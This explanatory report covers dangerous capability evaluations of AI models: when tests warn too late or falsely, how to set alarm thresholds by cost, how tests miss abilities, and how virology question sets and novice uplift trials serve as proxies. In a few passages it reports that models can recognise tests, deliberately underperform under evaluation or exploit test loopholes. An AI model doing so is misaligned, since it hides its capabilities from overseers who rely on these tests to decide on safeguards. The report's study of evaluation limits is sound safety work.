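# Lead time and reliability in dangerous capability evaluations

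## Why tests for dangerous capabilities settle the question late

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), an early statement of the idea, was concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. It listed nine abilities worth testing for, among them cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and building new AI systems, and proposed separate tests for whether a model is inclined to use such abilities. Developers now mostly work from a shorter list. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies, describes its members' practice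 and lists the usual subjects as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and autonomous AI research.

Developers use these tests to decide whether a risky activity, such as a training run, a public release, or use of the model inside the company, may go ahead. A developer first sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. One common threshold is the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to create and deploy a weapon of the kinds just listed. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) sets out the hypothesis behind this threshold, that a model might stand in for an expert adviser on weapons production and so greatly increase the number of people who could produce such weapons. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes a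 rule under which the activity may go ahead if the model falls below the threshold or adequate safeguards are in place. Several developers have published such rules as if-then commitments, which are promises to add particular safeguards or halt if a model reaches a particular capability.

Developers do much of the testing themselves, since they know the model's design and have the deepest access to it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most keep the assessment team separate from the team that builds the model, and some also separate the people who run the tests from those who decide what to do about the results. Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research play a growing part. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding this outside work amid doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.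 Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that until recently outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. A bad result at that point can still stop the release, but by then the company's own staff may have been using the model for months.

### From quick tests to slow ones

Tests vary widely in cost and in how much they prove, and those that prove more tend to cost more. Below, a model "passes" when it succeeds at the task, so a pass is the worrying result.

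The cheapest tests to run are question-and-answer benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a computer can score. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, for example, covers knowledge that might interest someone planning a biological, chemical or cyber attack. A developer can finish a round of these tests within days. If a new model scores consistently below an older one that the developer has already judged safe, testing can usually stop. A high score is much harder to interpret. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* gives the standard example. Models score among the top 1% of Biology Olympiad contestants, and some people infer that they could soon teach terrorists to make a deadly flu, while others reply that the exam mostly measures recall.

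In automated agent tasks, evaluators connect the model to tools and to software that lets it act over many steps, then give it a job with a checkable outcome. The job might be a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system, or a piece of AI research engineering that human experts have also attempted. A pass is firm evidence that the model can do that job. It is weaker evidence that the model could attack a real network, since capture the flag exercises cover only part of what such an attack involves. A fail may mean that the model lacks the skill or that the evaluators gave it poor tools.

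In expert probing, or red-teaming, specialists question the model directly. A virologist can follow up a vague answer, change the scenario, and notice a mistake that an automatic scorer would miss. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that a round of automated tests, expert work and review takes from a few days to a couple of weeks when a model is close to a threshold. If the experts cannot get professional-quality help from the model on a step that novices are known to find hard, that is decent evidence that the step is still an obstacle for a novice. If they can, they have shown that the model is useful to an expert who knows what to ask, but how much it would help a novice remains a matter of judgement.

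A controlled trial is meant to replace that judgement with a measurement. Researchers randomly assign participants to a group that works with the model or a group that has only ordinary internet access, and give both the same difficult task. The uplift is how much better people do with the model than without it. If the group with the model does far better, the trial comes closer than any other test to showing that the model would help a real attacker. But the organisers supply a goal and often a laboratory and materials, all of which an attacker would have to find himself. If both groups do well, the result may be alarming, but the model did not make the difference.

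A trial that finds no uplift needs equally careful reading. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, lists several ways a trial can miss a real effect. Search engines now include AI, so the comparison group may get some of the treatment by accident. Its members may also use a commercial chatbot at home in the evening. Paid volunteers may try less hard than a determined attacker would. If the trial is also small, a modest effect will be lost in the noise. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which tried out its protocol on volunteers, goes further. It concludes that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for such studies, which should describe how AI changes what people do instead of returning a single yes or no. If that is right, even the slowest and most expensive kind of test does not always give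 a clear answer.

No test measures the harm itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, notes that ethics or cost may prevent evaluators from running a dangerous task from end to end, so they test models on stand-in tasks and infer from the results whether the models could do the dangerous one.

### What passing and failing can prove

Suppose that making a certain weapon requires knowledge of the literature, sound planning, and the ability to work out why an experiment has failed. A model that fails an easy test of textbook knowledge lacks something the project needs, so the evaluator can rule out the capability (show with good confidence that the model lacks it) without testing the rest. Passing that test removes only one reason to think the model harmless, because the model may still be unable to plan the project or diagnose failed experiments.

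Evaluators can make a pass more informative by making the test harder, so that it covers more of the project under more realistic conditions. In the extreme case, the test would be exactly as hard as causing the harm. A pass would then settle the question, but only a model that already had the capability could pass. Until then, every model would fail, and a plain fail would not show whether a model was one generation short of the capability or five.

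For a stretch of development, models pass the easy tests but cannot yet pass the hard ones, and neither kind is decisive. Anthropic (2026) described being in this "zone of ambiguity" with biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those passes were not a strong argument that the risk was high. Buck Shlegeris, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, predicted more generally that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". An inability argument is the claim that a model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing.

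Ruling out a dangerous capability also depends on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to draw out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra computing or further training. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. In the spring of 2024, a cybersecurity benchmark found that GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5% of a set of software flaws known as buffer overflows. About two months later, a Google team reported that the same model, given better supporting software, exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. The first result had understated the model's ability by a factor of at least 14.

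Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper one. Taken strictly, that would mean no test can rule out a dangerous capability. The Frontier Model Forum takes the more practical view that a model far from a threshold can be cleared, because even a large measurement error would not bring it close. Barnett and Thiergart come closer to this view when they accept that, for misuse by humans, it is enough in principle for evaluators to be better than any attacker at getting dangerous work out of the model. A capability is then ruled out only for people whose techniques are no better than the evaluators'. Evaluators can reasonably assume this of amateurs, but the assumption is riskier for a state agency, and more so if the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leak. Users also keep finding better prompts and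 tools after a release, so the Forum suggests treating a result as valid for a limited time.

The model itself may also make a capability harder to rule out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts, notes that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that in some experiments models have performed below their ability when under evaluation. Either could make a model fail a test it could otherwise pass, and every attempt to rule out a capability relies on failed tests.

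### Three clocks

Tests also settle the question late for practical reasons. Strong tests are slow, and the Frontier Model Forum doubts that developers can run full simulations of a threat on every model. It suggests running them occasionally to gauge the general state of the technology. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial in biology and found that more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Developers also cannot test continuously, so a model may cross a threshold between rounds of testing. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models such testing mathematically and distinguishes the average delay before a test detects the crossing from the chance that the tests never detect it. In that model, varying the sensitivity of the tests typically changed the chance of never detecting the crossing much more than it changed the average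 delay.

Testing may also need to take longer. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a compulsory waiting period before a company uses a new model internally. The period would start at ten days and might rise to ninety, because some problems of more capable models, such as those that appear over long tasks or among many copies working together, are hard to bring out in a short test.

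Mitigation time is the time needed to put adequate safeguards in place after a warning, and it varies enormously. Filters that block dangerous questions and answers proved feasible for Anthropic at a reasonable cost. Protecting a model's weights against the most capable state hackers is much harder. Anthropic cites the research institute RAND, which judged that level of security "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

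Lead time is the time between a warning and the moment a model crosses the threshold. A warning is a late alarm if its lead time is shorter than the mitigation time, because safeguards won't be ready when the model crosses the threshold. Warnings that come after the crossing are also late alarms. A warning is a false alarm if the capability does not appear within a stated period.

In a hypothetical example of how these quantities interact, a developer releases a new model every three months. It tests for a dangerous capability with a controlled trial that takes six months, and it can run only one trial at a time. Building safeguards takes four months. Model 3 is the first to have the capability, though nobody knows this in advance.

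| Month | Release | Trial | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Model 1 | Trial of Model 1 begins | None |
| 3 | Model 2 | Trial of Model 1 continues | None |
| 6 | Model 3 (has the capability) | Model 1 fails; trial of Model 3 begins | None |
| 9 | Model 4 | Trial of Model 3 continues | None |
| 12 | Model 5 | Model 3 passes | Work begins |
| 15 | Model 6 | | Work continues |
| 16 | | | Ready |

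The trial's result is correct both times, but its lead time is minus six months. The safeguards arrive ten months after they were needed, when four dangerous models are already in use.

Even with a faster trial, the safeguards would be late. If the trial took two weeks, the developer would get the result for Model 3 half a month after its release and have safeguards ready in the middle of month 10, four and a half months late. A test that a model can pass only once it has the capability gives a lead time of zero at best, however quickly the test runs. To have safeguards ready by month 6, the developer would have to start work in month 2, when its newest model is Model 1, which lacks the capability and will fail the trial. The warning would have to come from an easier test that Model 1 does pass, and from a judgement about how capable the next two models will be.

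Such a warning can be wrong. Suppose the developer acts on Model 1's benchmark scores in month 2, having said it expects the capability within a year, but no model shows the capability in that time. By the definition above, the warning was a false alarm. The developer has spent four months of engineering on it, and legitimate users may have lost access to answers they needed. Whether the warning counts as a false alarm depends on the stated period. If the capability appears in month 18, the same warning looks more premature than mistaken.

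The developer could instead hold Model 3 back until the trial and the safeguards are finished. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that standards or regulation could set a minimum duration for testing before release. In the example, waiting would move the release from month 6 to month 16, while competitors carried on. It would protect the public from misuse of the released model, which is much of the concern in the biological case. But thieves could still take the weights in the meantime, and the delay would do nothing about harm from the company's own use of the model, where Apollo Research expects some of the most severe risks of losing control of an AI system to arise.

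### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a wider version of the same problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". They write that AI systems are rapidly becoming more capable, while evidence about the risks is slow to emerge and difficult to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society vulnerable.

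Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma to two sources. One is the state of the science, including current tests that do not reliably identify dangerous capabilities before release. The other is unequal information. Developers know what data they trained on, which safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, and much of this never becomes public. Competition and slow institutions make the dilemma worse, and would do so even if the evidence were good. Major legislation usually takes years to draft and put into effect, while the best models improve from month to month.

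Waiting too long corresponds closely to a late alarm. Acting too early covers more than responding to a false alarm, because a government can receive an accurate warning and still respond with a rule that does not work. Extra lead time is therefore useful only to those who know what measures to develop with it.

The tests can also mislead in both directions. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between test results before release and what happens afterwards. Benchmark scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice, which makes false alarms more likely. A dangerous ability could also go undetected if a model recognises a test and exploits loopholes in it, so that the alarm comes late. In 2025, several companies could not rule out through testing that their new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, and they released the models with additional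 safeguards without waiting for proof.

Some risks do not yet have a strong test to wait for. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra adds that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because AI that improves AI could change the situation suddenly. Cotra proposes that companies and outside investigators produce far more concrete evidence, and publish as much of it as they can, before anyone tries to certify that a system is safe.

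## The tradeoff as a statistical decision

A developer that needs months to build safeguards has to start before its AI models are dangerous, so it must decide how early. In a simple model of this decision, the developer tracks its AI models' scores on a proxy test, which is an easier measurement used in place of the harmful ability itself. The best score rises by *g* points a month. An AI model crosses the capability threshold at some score *D*, which nobody knows in advance. The developer's best guess for *D* is *m*, and its uncertainty follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation *s*, so *D* will be within *s* points of the guess about two times in three and within 2*s* points about 19 times in 20.

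The developer raises the alarm, and starts work on safeguards, when the score reaches *m* − *b*. The gap *b* is the safety buffer, the distance deliberately left between the level that triggers a response and the level thought dangerous. At the moment of the alarm the score still has *D* − (*m* − *b*) points to climb, so

lead time = (*b* + *D* − *m*) / *g* months.

On average *D* equals *m*, so the average lead time is *b*/*g*. Its standard deviation is *s*/*g*.

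Suppose that the score rises one point a month, that *s* is 4 points, and that safeguards take six months to build. An alarm counts as false if no model crosses the threshold within 12 months. One point a month is a plausible pace on at least one real scale. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index, and the best score on it rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models (models trained to reason at length before answering) appeared in September 2024. However, that index measures general ability, and nobody has identified the score on it at which models become dangerous.

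| Uncertainty *s* | Buffer *b* | Alarm comes in time | Alarm is false | In time and not false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 50% | 7% | 43% |
| 4 | 9 | 77% | 23% | 55% |
| 4 | 12 | 93% | 50% | 43% |
| 2 | 9 | 93% | 7% | 87% |

With a buffer of 6 points, the average lead time is exactly the six months that the safeguards need, so the alarm comes too late half the time. Doubling the buffer to 12 makes the alarm early enough in 93% of cases, but half of all alarms are then false. With either buffer, 43% of alarms are both in time and borne out within the year. A buffer of 9 raises that share to 55%, the highest for any buffer while *s* is 4. If the developer can halve *s*, the same buffer of 9 raises the share to 87% and reduces late alarms and false alarms to 7% each.

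Moving the alarm reduces one error but increases the other, while knowing more precisely which score corresponds to danger reduces both. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes one attempt to learn this, a workshop in which experts translated scores on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, into probabilities for a model of cyber risk. The paper describes the result as a preliminary demonstration, suitable for indicative estimates. A fully realistic pass-or-fail test would remove the uncertainty but offer no lower scores at which to set an alarm, so the developer needs a graded test whose score closely tracks the real danger.

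### Tornadoes and earthquakes

Weather forecasters have faced this tradeoff for decades, and their records show both kinds of change. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) examines 31 years of American warnings using signal detection theory, which distinguishes between how well a system can tell tornadoes from other storms and how much evidence forecasters require before they warn. In 1986 forecasters warned of about a quarter of tornadoes before they formed. By the early 2000s they warned of about two thirds, while the proportion of warnings that were false fell slowly. Part of the gain came from forecasters becoming more willing to warn in the late 1990s, but they also became better at telling the two kinds of storm apart, most likely because of a new radar network in the early 1990s.

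In 2012 the pattern changed abruptly. After the tornadoes of spring 2011, including the one that struck Joplin, Missouri, critics had called for fewer false alarms, and forecasters appear to have started demanding more evidence before issuing a warning. False alarms fell, but the share of tornadoes with advance warning also fell, from 70% in 2011 to about 50% in 2013–2016, and the average lead time of those warnings dropped from 18.8 minutes over the earlier period to 15.6. Shorter default warnings contributed to the decline. Brooks and Correia found no sign that overall skill had changed; forecasters had mostly accepted more missed tornadoes in exchange for fewer false alarms. A team at IDA, an American research institute, later found that since 2011 the Weather Service had met its goal for false alarms in nine of 12 years and had consistently missed its goals for detection and lead time.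 An agency can always improve its false alarm figure by warning less, so it can meet a target for that figure alone without forecasting any better.

Earthquake alerts involve the same tradeoff on a timescale of seconds. *The transformer earthquake alerting model* (2020), which describes a machine-learning system for predicting shaking, reports that a lower alarm threshold gives users earlier warnings but more false alarms.

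### Setting the alarm by cost

The best place for the alarm depends on what each error costs. Let the early cost be the cost of each month for which safeguards stand ready before anyone needs them, such as engineers' time and refusals to legitimate users. Let the late cost be the expected harm from each month in which a dangerous model lacks adequate safeguards. Now suppose the developer considers moving the alarm slightly earlier. If the safeguards were going to be early anyway, the change adds to the early cost. If they were going to be late, it saves some of the late cost. The developer should keep moving the alarm until the two effects balance:

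(chance of being late) × (late cost) = (chance of being early) × (early cost).

Since the two chances add up to one,

best chance of being late = early cost / (early cost + late cost).

Economists derived this rule for more ordinary problems. *The value of reliability* (Fosgerau and Karlström, 2010) applies it to a traveller who must choose when to leave for an appointment without knowing how long the trip will take. *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (Rossi, Prestwich and colleagues, 2012) gives the version from inventory theory, in which a newspaper seller should stock enough copies that the chance of running out equals the cost of an unsold copy divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of an unmet request.

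If a month of lateness is 20 times as bad as a month of earliness, the optimal probability of being late is 1/21, or about 5%. In a normal distribution, that share of cases falls more than about 1.67 standard deviations below the mean. The buffer must therefore cover the six points the score gains during mitigation plus 1.67 × 4 points for uncertainty, or about 12.7 points in total.

| Late cost ÷ early cost | Best chance of being late | *b* if *s* = 4 | False alarms | *b* if *s* = 2 | False alarms |
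|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 6.0 | 7% | 6.0 | under 1% |
| 5 | 17% | 9.9 | 30% | 7.9 | 2% |
| 20 | 5% | 12.7 | 57% | 9.3 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% | 15.3 | 80% | 10.7 | 25% |

At a ratio of 20 and an uncertainty of 4, a developer that sets its alarm perfectly should still expect 57% of its alarms to be false. A run of false alarms is therefore weak evidence that someone set the alarm badly. Such a run may occur simply because lateness is very harmful and the test is imprecise.

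Small errors in the buffer add little to the expected cost. With the ratio at 20, the best buffer has an expected cost of 8.3 months of the early cost, and a 12-month buffer has one of 8.5. A 6-month buffer raises it to 33.5 because the developer is late so often. Halving *s*, and resetting the alarm to match, halves the minimum to about 4.2. Fosgerau and Karlström proved more generally that, for a distribution of any given shape, the best head start and the minimum expected cost both rise linearly with the standard deviation. A developer can use this result to judge whether a better test would be worth paying for.

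*The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019) reached a similar conclusion about earthquakes. It simulated an alert system that knows each earthquake's size and location perfectly but still cannot predict exactly how hard the ground will shake at a given place. In one case, the user suffers damage when shaking exceeds 20% of the acceleration of gravity, and that damage costs 100 times as much as taking cover. If the user acts only when the system expects shaking above that level, the alerts save 28% of the avoidable cost. If the user acts whenever the expected shaking exceeds 6.4%, they save 80%, although 79% of the alerts are false. This example makes early alarms look more worthwhile than they would be in AI, because building safeguards costs more than getting under a desk. Minson and colleagues also found that alerts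 are of little use when acting costs nearly as much as the damage, and gave the example of nuclear power plants, where an emergency shutdown costs more than 250 million dollars.

At the other extreme, a precaution with benefits and no costs needs no alarm. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), a paper on early warnings of tipping points, notes that such a measure should simply go ahead as insurance. The cost rule gives the same answer, since the optimal chance of being late is zero when being early costs nothing.

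Another way to set an alarm is to fix the false alarm rate first and then look for as much lead time as possible. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) takes this approach to predicting when an ability will appear during a training run. It allows alarms on at most 5% of the runs in which the ability never arrives. It also scores each forecasting rule jointly on how well it separates the runs that gain the ability from those that do not and how far ahead it warns, since a rule could separate them perfectly by detecting the ability only as it appears. These are sensible criteria for comparing forecasting methods, but a strict cap on false alarms can make safeguards late if it is used to decide when to build them. In the worked example with *s* at 4, keeping false alarms to 5% of all alarms means a buffer of only 5.4 points, and the safeguards would be late 56% of the time.

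The cost rule also depends on details that are easy to get wrong, such as how long the response takes. *From trends to optimized forecasts* separates the time needed to decide on a response from the time needed to carry it out, and both use up lead time. If the company in the example spends two months debating whether the alarm is real, a buffer of 12 gives it enough time in 84% of cases instead of 93%.

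The best buffer also depends on the shape of the costs. Fosgerau and Karlström assumed that the cost of lateness builds up steadily, with no fixed penalty for being late at all. That may be reasonable for a commuter, but it is less reasonable if someone is waiting to misuse a model on the day it becomes capable enough, or if a thief needs only one chance to copy its weights. If being late at all adds a fixed cost equal to 100 months of the early cost, and the ratio stays at 20, the best buffer rises from 12.7 points to about 15.1.

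The hardest quantity to estimate is *s*. Sellers usually have to estimate demand from a few past sales, and the standard methods return a single best order without showing how uncertain it is. Rossi and colleagues address this by calculating a range of possible best orders, with upper and lower limits on the cost of each. An AI developer may have no past crossings of the relevant threshold to learn from. If the developer believes that *s* is 4 when it is actually 8, a buffer of 12.7 will leave it late about 20% of the time, four times as often as intended.

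### Tests that miss what is there

The analysis so far has assumed that the developer reads its models' scores without error and is uncertain only about where danger begins. In practice, tests also miss abilities that models have, as early tests of GPT-4 Turbo on software flaws did. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han of Teesside University, focuses on this problem. In their model, everyone knows which level of danger matters, but tests may fail to show that an AI system has reached it.

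The model puts danger on a single scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in the illustrations. An AI system has a true level *y*, which evaluators cannot see but estimate by running tests aimed at different levels. The system always fails tests aimed above *y*, and tests aimed at or below *y* may not reveal what it can do. The estimate is the highest level that any test has revealed, so it can be too low but never too high.

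How often the tests succeed depends on a sensitivity function, *r*. For a system that has reached level *u*, the value *r*(*u*) is the rate, per unit of the scale, at which tests aimed near that level detect it. In a very thin slice of the scale, the chance of a detection is *r*(*u*) times the slice's width. The estimate stays at or below some level *x* only if the tests fail in every slice between *x* and *y*. Multiplying the chances of all those failures together gives the probability that the estimate is no higher than *x*:

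*F*(*x*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *x* to *y*.

The integral is the total sensitivity of the tests between the two levels. If *r* has the same value *k* everywhere, the formula becomes exp(−*k*(*y* − *x*)), and the estimate settles at about 1/*k* below the true level. The estimate is too low by half a unit on average when the tests have a rate of 2 per unit, and by two units when the rate is 0.5.

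If *x* is the capability threshold, the same formula gives the chance that the tests have not yet detected a crossing. That chance shrinks as the system moves further past the threshold, because more of the tests can succeed. Bova and colleagues use it to calculate the expected lag, the average time between a crossing and its detection, counting only crossings that the tests eventually detect.

They illustrate this with a threshold at level 5, danger that rises one level per time step, and two sets of tests, one with four times the detection rate of the other. The expected lag is 0.5 steps with the stronger set and 1.5 with the weaker. Rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their figures. Quadrupling the detection rate cuts the expected lag only threefold because the weaker set has a chance of just under 0.1 of missing the crossing altogether, and the average leaves out those cases, which would have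 had the longest lags.

They then let both sets of tests thin out above level 6, where the detection rate falls to 0.1, as might happen if evaluators ran out of money for harder tests. The stronger set is barely affected, because it usually detects the crossing between levels 5 and 6. The weaker set now has a 0.4 chance of missing the crossing completely, but its expected lag falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27 because many late detections have become misses, which the average excludes. An evaluator who watched only the average lag would conclude that the tests had improved. If the threshold lies above the point where testing thins out, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

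All these detections come after the crossing, so evaluators can gain lead time only by watching for an earlier threshold. With a constant rate *k*, they need a gap of about 3/*k* levels to have a 95% chance of detecting the earlier crossing before the system reaches the dangerous level. That is 1.5 levels for the stronger tests and six for the weaker ones. The illustration has only five levels below the dangerous one, so the weaker tests cannot reach 95% however low evaluators set the earlier threshold. Evaluators must also widen the gap by the number of levels the system will gain during mitigation.

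Lowering the threshold appears to have no downside in this model because Bova and colleagues exclude false positives to keep the mathematics manageable. They acknowledge that real tests can produce them. An early threshold can cause false alarms even without false positives. A test may correctly show that a system has reached level 3, and the developer may respond, but progress may then stall before level 5. To weigh the benefits of an earlier threshold against its drawbacks, a developer has to combine the two approaches, adding an allowance for missed abilities to the allowance for uncertainty about where danger begins.

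Bova and colleagues also ask which levels of ability evaluators with a limited budget should test. If evaluators test only around their best estimate of current ability, each underestimate feeds into the next, and a sudden rise can surprise them. If they test only around the dangerous level, they may detect nothing for years and conclude that there is no hurry. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between the two. The tests of current ability would show whether danger is approaching, and the harder tests would limit how long ability could be past the dangerous level before evaluators noticed.

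### Beyond a single steady scale

Both models put danger on one scale, but developers watch several abilities at once. If a company sets five independent alarms, each with a 5% chance of being late, the chance that at least one is late is about 23%. If each alarm has a false alarm rate of 57%, at least one false alarm is almost certain. These figures are unreliable because they assume independence, and real capabilities tend to improve together. A system could also become dangerous through a combination of abilities, such as long-term planning and deception, without crossing the threshold for any of them. Bova and colleagues name such combinations as an open problem for their approach.

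The alarm-setting model also assumes steady progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best score on its index accelerated by 90% in April 2024. In the worked example, if the pace doubled just after the alarm, the average lead time from a 12-point buffer would fall to six months, and the developer's chance of being late would rise from 7% to 50%. A jump would be worse, because a new model that scored 12 points above its predecessor could set off the alarm and reach the expected danger level on the same day. Smaller steps between models or tests during training would help with such jumps, but a more precise estimate of *m* would not.

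Progress can also stop before a crossing. The worked example assumes that a crossing always happens eventually, so all its false alarms are premature. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* distinguishes training runs that would have gained an ability with a larger budget from runs that had learned the wrong internal structure, and it regards alarms on the first kind as legitimate. A company that has seen no crossing after 12 months may not know which kind of case it is in, or therefore whether to keep its safeguards in place.

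The costs are even harder to agree on. Brooks and Correia knew of no work that had estimated the costs of missed tornadoes and false warnings, despite decades of records. Some of the feared harms from AI have never happened, so estimates of the cost of a late response rest largely on judgement. A developer also pays for most of the early engineering and loses sales when safeguards refuse legitimate requests, while the public would bear most of the harm from a late response. If the developer puts the cost ratio at 5 and a regulator puts it at 100, their alarms under the rule are more than five months apart, even if they agree about every test result.

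## Biology knowledge tests as proxies for real-world harm

The developer in the worked example tracked a rising proxy score but could only guess what score would indicate danger. In biology, the proxy has usually been a set of exam-style questions. According to METR (2026), AI companies could until recently help rule out biological risk by showing that their models scored below human experts on such questions. In early 2025 models began to outscore the experts, but it remained unclear whether an untrained person could do difficult laboratory work with the help of a high-scoring model.

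Evaluators cannot test the harm itself, so the closest safe substitute is a slow trial in which novices attempt harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills. The largest such trial published by early 2026, which a METR researcher helped lead, took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR estimates that the best-known set of virology questions cost about $0.4 million to create, and a developer can test a new model on it in days. But most biology question sets become too easy for new models within months, so METR thinks the yearly costs of the two methods are closer than the costs of a single trial and a single question set.

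### From knowledge to a weapon

Someone trying to make a biological weapon would need relevant knowledge, a workable plan, the practical skill to carry it out, and a product that worked as a weapon. Each kind of test covers only some of these requirements.

| Stage | Tests that bear on it | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Question sets on facts and troubleshooting | Whether a novice would know what to ask |
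| Planning | Computer-based design tasks; trials in which experts grade written plans | Whether the plan would work in a laboratory |
| Hands-on work | Laboratory trials with harmless materials | Obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, joining the steps together |
| Usable weapon | None that evaluators could run safely | The whole stage |

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, notes that researchers have distinguished access to information from practical skill since this literature began. Much of the difference is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice or by watching someone experienced. One example is judging by eye whether cells are healthy. A model that can state the relevant facts may still be unable to pass on this kind of skill.

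### The Virology Capabilities Test

*AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity research group SecureBio designed to measure some of this tacit knowledge with written questions. SecureBio recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and nearly six on average. Sixty-eight of them contributed more than 500 questions drawn from their own work. Each question describes a laboratory situation, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio discarded those that non-experts could answer by searching the web. The remaining 322 questions concentrate on methods that could serve either legitimate research or misuse, but omit a small amount of material that SecureBio considered too hazardous.

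In the multiple-choice version, the test-taker must select all the true statements from a list. Even with only four statements, a blind guess would be right about one time in 16, so scores look low compared with ordinary exam scores. As a human baseline, SecureBio gave expert virologists questions in their stated specialities, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the full test and outscored 94% of the experts on the questions each had answered.

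Scores have risen since. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done so. GPT-5.5 also beat all the experts on SecureBio's companion tests of molecular biology and human pathogens.

The comparison with experts makes these models sound more reliable than they are. o3 outscored 94% of the virologists while getting more than half of the questions wrong, and GPT-5.5 got nearly half wrong. A virologist may recognise a bad answer and ask again, but a novice is more likely to act on it. SecureBio's explanation for the low human scores is that the answer key records what several virologists agreed on, and individual experts were worse than expected at identifying that consensus. Models may be good at it because they have learned from the writings of so many people.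 In a few cases the models' answers consistently differed from the key, which led SecureBio to ask how to measure progress once expert opinion is no longer reliable.

The test was also published too late to give early warning of models beating the median expert. The first to do so, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was released in February 2024, 14 months before SecureBio published the test in April 2025. Running an existing test on each new model avoids this delay. However, models now beat every expert, so comparing them with experts no longer separates one leading model from another, and developers need another way to judge what a higher score means.

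SecureBio says the test does not measure how hazardous a model is, since all the methods it covers are used daily in beneficial research. It partly accepts the objection that only someone with considerable training could ask such detailed questions, but replies that manuals, tutorials and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point of getting stuck, which is where the test begins. Researchers can measure whether beginners actually benefit.

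### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI helps novices with this kind of question. "In silico" means that all the work was done on a computer. Ten participants without scientific backgrounds answered questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the ordinary internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, each did coding and design tasks under one of these two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

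On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without it and 22.2% for experts. Across all eight sets of tasks, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

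The size of this effect depends partly on how SecureBio chose the questions. It had removed those that a non-expert could answer by searching the web, so non-experts with only the web were almost bound to do badly. Real laboratory work also involves many things that a beginner can look up. Easy access to information seems to reduce the benefit of AI, because the only set of tasks on which AI brought no gain was a long virology design exercise in which everyone received the published paper that contained the key method. Participants without AI scored 58.2%, against 53.4% with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this happened because participants had to read the paper but no longer had to search for it. The result is weaker evidence than the others, because part of the instructions was missing by mistake and some models refused to help.

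The novices also did worse with the models than the models did alone. On one set of laboratory questions, the best model scored 60.5% by itself, while novices with AI scored 42.2%. If people misuse or ignore good advice even when the whole task is on a screen, a model's own score may be a poor predictor of what they will achieve at a laboratory bench.

### Novices in the laboratory

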